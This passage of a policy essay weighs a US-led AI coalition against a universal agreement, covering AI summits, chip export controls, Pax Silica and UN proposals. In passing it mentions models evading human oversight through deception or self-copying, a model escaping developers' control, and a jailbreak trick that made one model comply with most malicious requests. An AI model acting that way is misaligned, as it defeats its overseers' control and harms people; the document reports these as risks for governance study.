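# Should AI governance rest on a US-led allied coalition or a universal agreement?

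## What the two approaches are and which arrangements already exist

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. People everywhere use those systems, and a dangerous one could do harm far from the country where its developer trained it. Governments have therefore looked for ways to make rules together, but they disagree about which states should take part. One camp wants an allied coalition in which the United States and friendly states set the rules, share AI technology among themselves and withhold some of it from outsiders. The other wants a universal agreement open to every state, including China. Such an agreement could range from a discussion forum at the United Nations to a binding treaty.

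Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, describes them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so any agreement about frontier AI needs a way to be updated. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it, for example by inspecting data centres.

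Chips matter to the debate because they are the input to frontier AI that a government can most easily withhold. Anyone can copy software, and researchers publish or change jobs, but very few factories can make the best chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced designs. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced kind. Japanese and American firms supply much of the remaining equipment, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. China has its own chip factories and designers, the best known of which is Huawei, but the firms that carry out the hardest steps are all in the United States or in countries and territories that work closely with it.

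### Who may join, and how far members bind themselves

The debate often conflates who may join an arrangement with how much its members commit to, but these can vary independently. A small group of allies may promise very little, while nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into factories. Someone who dislikes "global AI governance" may object to China's presence or to vague promises, and a smaller membership would address only the first objection.

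The narrowest option is a closed coalition, which admits no members beyond its founders. Japan and the Netherlands formed something like one with the United States in 2023, when they agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, each under its own law. An open coalition starts with a similar group but later admits other states that accept its terms. One example is Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains that began in December 2025.

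A US–China deal fits neither approach. It covers the two countries whose companies build most frontier AI but leaves out all others, including US allies. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a very limited deal of this kind, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A universal forum, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets every state take part without binding any of them to rules. A universal treaty would be open to every state and would bind those that ratified it, but none exists for frontier AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a narrower treaty banning weapons that kill without human control.

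A coalition that stays open to new members could end up close to universal. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether states that already trust each other should settle the rules first, or whether China should take part in writing them.

### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have tried several answers to the membership question at a series of AI summits.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | US signed | China signed |
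|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 countries and blocs | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

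Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with about 150 representatives from government, industry, research and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its decision to invite China split the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting, according to Forrest and Devlin (2023) in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. But Bob Seely, an MP who also favoured a tougher China policy, broadly welcomed the invitation. He accepted that China might watch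 what others did and then go its own way, but he thought it wrong to exclude the country before the conversation had started.

UK prime minister Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Inviting China was awkward at the time because Washington had just tightened its chip export controls. A day later, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures", as *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, noted. Chatham House still favoured inviting China, partly because China had already written its own detailed AI rules.

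China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and others that no agreement with it was possible. "Both were wrong", he said. He had a point about the possibility of an agreement, but Truss's claim was about compliance, which Bletchley could not test. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ, so it is hard to say what a government would have to do to break that promise.

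On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The participant list in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China, and Sunak called the governments on it "like-minded". The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry later said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although he was missing from the official photograph. The summit's statement about danger was therefore open to everyone, but work on the models themselves was limited to the smaller group, which said it would look to expand its cooperation to further countries.

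Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' text, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Among its aims is to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley declaration, which China had signed. A wider group of ministers then went further than Bletchley on substance. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were meaningful help to non-state actors in making chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability to evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. Sixteen companies from the US, China, Europe and the Middle East signed separate safety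 commitments.

China's government took part in Seoul in person but did not sign the ministers' statement. This is weak evidence that agreement gets more specific once China is outside, because Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul list. The Seoul signatories are also not much of an alliance, since they include India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

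Ministers had meant to discuss proposals for the thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, but France had other priorities. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a turn from safety to investment and adoption at an event with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS counted 61 signatories to the final statement, including China. The US and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported, and said the United States would work with partners but not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance.

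Supporters of a coalition usually worry that China will refuse to join a universal arrangement or will cheat on it, but in Paris it was the United States, not China, that declined to sign the summit statement. The statement contained so little about safety, however, that the refusal is better evidence of Washington's dislike of multilateral language than of what it would accept in a narrower deal on dangerous capabilities. CSIS reported that some European officials were considering asking for an end to the summits because they saw few tangible results.

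The series continued in New Delhi, where about 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and 88 countries and organisations adopted the declaration. Three more joined later, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The endorsers listed in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) include the US, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Ukraine. Very few other texts on AI have brought those governments together, and the declaration's contents help explain how it did. The signatories "take note" of a series of voluntary initiatives on access, skills and science. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention frontier AI or the Seoul thresholds.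 Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

The US and China have both signed two of the five texts, Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither requires signatories to do anything that another government could verify.

### Bodies between a club and the whole world

Some older institutions have a restricted core and a wider circle of states around it. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They were the first AI standard that any group of governments had agreed. The principles are an OECD recommendation, which is not legally binding but carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will try to carry it out, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation. The following month the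 leaders of the G20, a group that includes China, endorsed AI principles that drew on the OECD's text. This is a modest precedent for what coalition supporters have in mind, where a club writes a standard and outsiders take it up. However, it committed the outsiders to very little, since the G20 version is not binding either.

The OECD also houses the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with fifteen founding members. They now participate on an equal footing, and other countries may apply if they meet its conditions, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing membership to 46 countries by the OECD's count. China is not a member.

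The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, with eleven actions on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Only the G7 countries and the EU wrote the code, but other governments can support it through a Friends Group, which Japan set up in May 2024. The group had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 it had 66 members, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Everything in the group's action plan is voluntary.

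The OECD runs a reporting scheme that is the closest thing the process has to a check. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code. The first round opened in February 2025 and brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler version, designed with smaller firms in mind, followed in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that a company may take part only if its home jurisdiction meets one of several conditions. The reports make it easier to compare what companies say about their own practices, but filing is voluntary, and self-description falls well short of verification.

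Only the Council of Europe has adopted binding law. This human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that non-European countries may join. Non-members that helped draft the convention can sign it, but any other state must wait until it takes effect and then needs an invitation approved by all existing parties. China took no part in the drafting, so any party could veto its entry.

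By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to its page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and, since September 2024, the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. It was therefore not yet in force, and the EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member.

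Even if it were in force, the convention would apply unevenly to frontier developers. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to these companies, whereas Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

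## The case for a US-led coalition, and how its chip controls have worked

The fullest statement of the case for a coalition is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Amodei starts from the prediction that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends continue for another year or two. A government with 100 million such workers could, for example, put 10 million of them on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

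Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that AI could remove this dependence, and treats China's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as an early example. Amodei thinks such repression could become permanent.

Supporters of a coalition argue that democracies can do something about this because they control the supply of chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

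Amodei therefore wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks and spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonising drug approvals, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet its standards. Over time, the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would both grow. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes. If that proves impossible, he argues, democracies would still be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed out.

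This mechanism should work better on Brazil or Indonesia than on China. A country that wants advanced chips but cannot make them has a lot to gain from membership. China is building its own supply chain, and joining would require its government to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Universal membership would therefore require either political change in Beijing or a coalition lead so large that China would lose more by refusing than by complying.

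Anthropic also argues that an American lead is good for safety. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. US government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. These findings are a good reason to want Chinese companies to improve their practices, but they could support talks with China as easily as exclusion. Anthropic says it favours such talks and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

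### Where the idea came from

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee efforts to build superintelligence. In July 2024, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the future was a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, and called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries. He still included the IAEA as one possible model and wrote that setting global norms would require dialogue with China, so he had mostly changed his view of which arrangement should come first.

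Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wanted the US government to run its development with close democratic allies. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would share the civilian benefits. He modelled this on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner also thought a clear lead would allow time for safety work. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, published in September 2026, starts from the same premise.

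### Whether talk of a race serves AI companies

Critics call this way of thinking AI nationalism. They point out that the companies warning about China stand to profit from a race with it, because a race gives governments a reason to buy their products and regulate them lightly. They also argue that an authoritarian government may repress its own citizens without threatening other countries. Finally, they warn of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself for defence, a rival sees preparations for an attack and arms in response, and both end up less safe.

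Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks what a "lead in AI" consists of. America might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI running in more factories, and neither advantage matters militarily unless it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when discussing China he assumes that AI will remain an obedient tool of governments.

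The evidence on the companies' motives is mixed, and it doesn't settle whether the argument is correct. In his essay, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, both of which would bind Anthropic. Anthropic also stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned firms worldwide in September 2025, according to Chhabra, and presumably lost customers as a result. But Anthropic does not sell chips, so export controls do it little harm and hold back its Chinese competitors.

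Anthropic partly answers the point about aggression by citing Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments and the export of surveillance technology to other autocracies. The security dilemma is harder to answer. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that a lasting US advantage was near. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, but the danger in this scenario comes while the United States is still building that lead.

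### From the "small yard" to Pax Silica

The existing coalition began with restrictions on exports to China. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest.

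American law alone could not cut off the supply of chipmaking machines, because the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have replaced many of the lost American sales. The restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands agreed to in 2023 therefore mattered a great deal, though their cooperation was not entirely voluntary. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* explains that the United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so it can restrict some of its allies' exports without their agreement.

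Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration went further and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and most countries fell in between. India was in this middle tier and would have needed licences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in it too. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The tiers had made chips harder to divert to China, but they had also shown friendly governments that Washington did not fully trust them. Doing that repeatedly could make it harder for a coalition to attract members.

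Trump's alternative was to export more American AI. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to sell complete packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". Amodei criticises this outlook in his essay, arguing that governments which treat AI as an instrument of trade policy have underestimated the technology.

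The disagreement sharpened in December 2025, when the administration allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the decision as a "moving gap" doctrine, in which China may buy what the United States has already surpassed and the revenue helps pay for the next generation. It also calls the decision a concession to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Amodei said that selling such chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

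Pax Silica began in the same month. Its seven original signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and it had 25 by August 2026, according to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India joined in February. Ten more joined at a summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026). The UAE and Qatar, both monarchies, are also members.

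With these governments in it, Pax Silica is not a coalition of democracies. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, does not mention democracy, human rights or the testing of AI models. Its signatories agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. A country's ability to contribute counts for more than its system of government. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, brings money from its sovereign wealth funds, and the Elcano Royal Institute adds that the country has taken clear steps to distance itself from China.

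Pax Silica also departs from Amodei's design on safety. Amodei wants members to coordinate binding rules on dangerous capabilities. But the 35 countries that signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI in June 2026 committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said that month that "there's no ceiling to technology", as *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported. So far, Pax Silica offers very little to people who support a coalition because it could make frontier AI safer.

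In November 2026 ten members, including India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and adopted a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. The technologies range from software and materials to manufacturing know-how, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies and proposed five working groups.

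The countries that signed the AI supply chain declaration did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on legally binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The text does not name China, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). A member could therefore keep selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories and still claim to honour the declaration, as long as its own law allowed the sales.

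Before the signing, some EU countries objected even to these terms, citing vague definitions and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were not among the first ten signatories, though Open Magazine reported that they were expected to follow within days.

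Pax Silica has not produced much else yet. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. They included a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and a pilot project to track cargo through Panama. The coalition's main achievement, if it has one, is still the chip controls that came before it.

### What the chip controls have achieved

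The controls have left China short of the best chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China cannot legally buy EUV machines, so its factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity. They also cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

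Estimates of the gap vary widely. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers probably produced around a hundred times as many. Multiplying these numbers gives a gap of roughly 400 to one, while the Huawei figure for 2026 implies 25 to one. The comparisons cover different companies and years, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Both figures also come from Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls. The US lead is clear enough, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to carry much weight.

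Production also understates what Chinese developers can use, because they have foreign chips as well, some of them smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. In one case, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

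Chinese companies can also use restricted American chips legally, because US law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet from another country. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their leading models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. The gap in compute narrows when Anthropic counts what each side can use. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

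The gap between the models is far smaller. Anthropic puts the best Chinese models "at least several months" behind the best American ones, and admits that such estimates are uncertain. If compute matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, a country with a tenth of the compute or less should be further behind.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get around the controls. Besides smuggling chips and renting them abroad, they use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says they have used distillation on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It believes closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Another explanation is that good ideas spread quickly and skilled researchers can do a lot with limited hardware. If so, tighter controls would add less than Anthropic hopes.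 Anthropic replies that researchers need a lot of compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the evidence cannot separate them well. The best evidence that the controls work comes from China's own AI executives, some of whom have said that a shortage of chips is a main constraint and blamed the controls for it. They have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage would excuse their trailing and help them argue for subsidies, but they are better placed than anyone in Washington to know what is slowing them down. Without the controls, Chinese models would probably be closer to the frontier, or at it. Still, a lead of several months is much less than supporters wanted, and it may be too short for the safety work they hope to do in that time.

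### Huang's objection and the bills in Congress

Jensen Huang thinks the controls are counterproductive. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argues that Chinese companies that cannot rely on American chips will buy from Huawei instead. Their orders will pay for better Chinese chips, and programmers will learn to write software for those chips. Eventually, in his view, China will no longer need American technology, and Washington will lose its leverage.

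Supporters of the controls reply that China had already decided on self-sufficiency. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls began, and quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's efforts. The Elcano Royal Institute, which is less hawkish than Anthropic, also doubts that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia, because Chinese developers design their systems to work with several kinds of chip.

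This reply shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard. Government money can build a factory, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's. Huang is probably right that the controls gave Huawei customers, but the production figures suggest that Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for them, largely because of the separate controls on chipmaking machines. His objection is therefore much stronger against restricting chips alone than against restricting both chips and machines. It would also be stronger if Chinese firms learned to build the machines themselves. The Elcano Royal Institute expects China to dominate some important parts of chipmaking within a few years.

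Members of Congress who want tighter controls have tried to restrict both. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the versions under discussion in early December:

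- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

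Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, according to Faisal, but Congress had not yet passed it. Also on 3 December, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. By then Nvidia had stopped selling H200s there under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

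Amodei supports the MATCH Act, but it is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the coalition he describes. In his essay, each member keeps "full authority over its own affairs". Under the Act, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have five months to adopt a policy written in Washington. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the cost to the Netherlands would be considerable. Negotiators have already softened the bill, and ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where it previously faced an outright ban.

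## The case for a universal agreement, and what the UN has achieved

The Netherlands and Japan can bargain with their chipmaking machines, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Supporters of a universal agreement think those countries should have a say too. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives the fullest case for such an agreement. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

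The advisers looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group.

The number of countries that joined all seven initiatives means little, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The advisers also left out UN texts, such as the two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. But the figure of 118 countries that joined none is harder to dismiss, because joining just one would have taken a country off the list. Some of the initiatives accept outside supporters, but the advisers doubted that this would bring in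 enough countries fast enough. The same doubt applies to Amodei's plan to start with democracies and admit others later.

The advisory body also described a lack of coordination. Regions and standards organisations could end up with incompatible rules, and UN agencies had produced 29 non-binding documents on AI in particular fields without an overall strategy. Finally, the advisers found a gap in implementation, since nobody could hold governments and companies to the many promises they had made.

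They accepted that small groups make sense while governments are still experimenting. Later on, they argued, such groups defeat their own purposes, because a country outside the rules can attract developers by asking less of them. Their seven recommendations were:

- a scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities and risks
- a policy dialogue, twice a year, between governments, companies and civil society
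- an exchange where standards organisations would agree on definitions and ways to measure AI systems
- a network of training centres offering expertise, compute and data
- a global fund to help pay for these in countries that cannot afford them
- a framework for sharing and governing training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of these would let the UN stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model. The advisers considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not recommend one. They concluded that nobody had yet made the case for it and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They said this could change if developers came close to building AI that people could not control, or if AI systems showed signs of superintelligence.

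This position is awkward because the advisers also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. Chemical weapons control, one of their own precedents, took from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. If governments began negotiating an agency only when superintelligence seemed near, they would probably not finish in time.

### Ryan's two arguments against a coalition

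Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, wants to go much further than the advisers did. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, his June 2026 reply to Amodei's essay, he welcomes Amodei's call for mandatory testing of frontier models but thinks the international half of the plan is its weak point.

Ryan argues that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI's help, or a model that had escaped its developers' control, would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. He also argues that legitimacy requires giving states some part in shaping the rules they are expected to keep, and developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Yet many of them are among the most exposed, he writes, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences.

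The point about borders is a good reason to include China, but it does not show that every country has to join. The rules need to reach the places where people build and run dangerous models. For frontier AI, those are mostly the United States and China, so a deal between the two would meet much of Ryan's concern. Wider membership matters more for older models. As the advisory body observed, the cost of any given AI system falls over time, even while the most advanced ones get more expensive. Within a few years, developers in dozens of countries could have a capability that only a few companies have today.

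The South-East Asian countries that host data centres for Chinese developers already matter to AI governance. Washington can pressure their governments, but having their cooperation would be easier.

The legitimacy argument is weaker than it sounds, as one of the advisers' own examples helps show. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, largely because banks are wary of countries on its blacklist. So states will adopt rules that others wrote if staying outside harms them enough. But they often pass the required laws and then enforce them poorly. That may be tolerable in banking, but much less so with biological weapons, where a single lax country could be enough to allow an attack.

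### Testing the nuclear analogy

Ryan uses nuclear governance as his model for a better arrangement, writing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections "were designed for rivals as well as friends". This is true, and it is the best historical evidence for his side. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its foundation in 1957. They negotiated much of the treaty together during the Cold War, and nearly every state has since joined it.

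The treaty treated its members unequally, though. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and required all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Those others must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals through separate treaties with each other. If governments copied the treaty's inspection rules for AI, inspectors would spend their time in countries that have no frontier AI, and the US and China would be largely exempt.

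Supplier clubs also worked beside the universal treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear technology. China joined only in 2004. The treaty gave these controls a purpose that most of the world had accepted, and the controls made it harder to cheat on the treaty. The nuclear record suggests that a coalition and a universal agreement can support each other. But the suppliers mainly wanted to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the chip controls are aimed at one of the two leading AI powers, so China has much less reason to accept them than it had to accept limits on nuclear exports to others.

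The advisory body was more cautious than Ryan about the analogy with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide, and require particular materials, most of which are held by governments. The advisers expected AI weapons to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

Ryan himself raises another difficulty, which is that in 2001 the United States withdrew from talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, and he wants the General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance in capability. He would also give a body with broad membership the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

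### What the supporters want from it

Support for a universal agreement comes from people and governments with different aims. Guterres talks mostly about inclusion. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for a global governance mechanism that would give more access to the billions of people left out of AI, and that he said any agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety.

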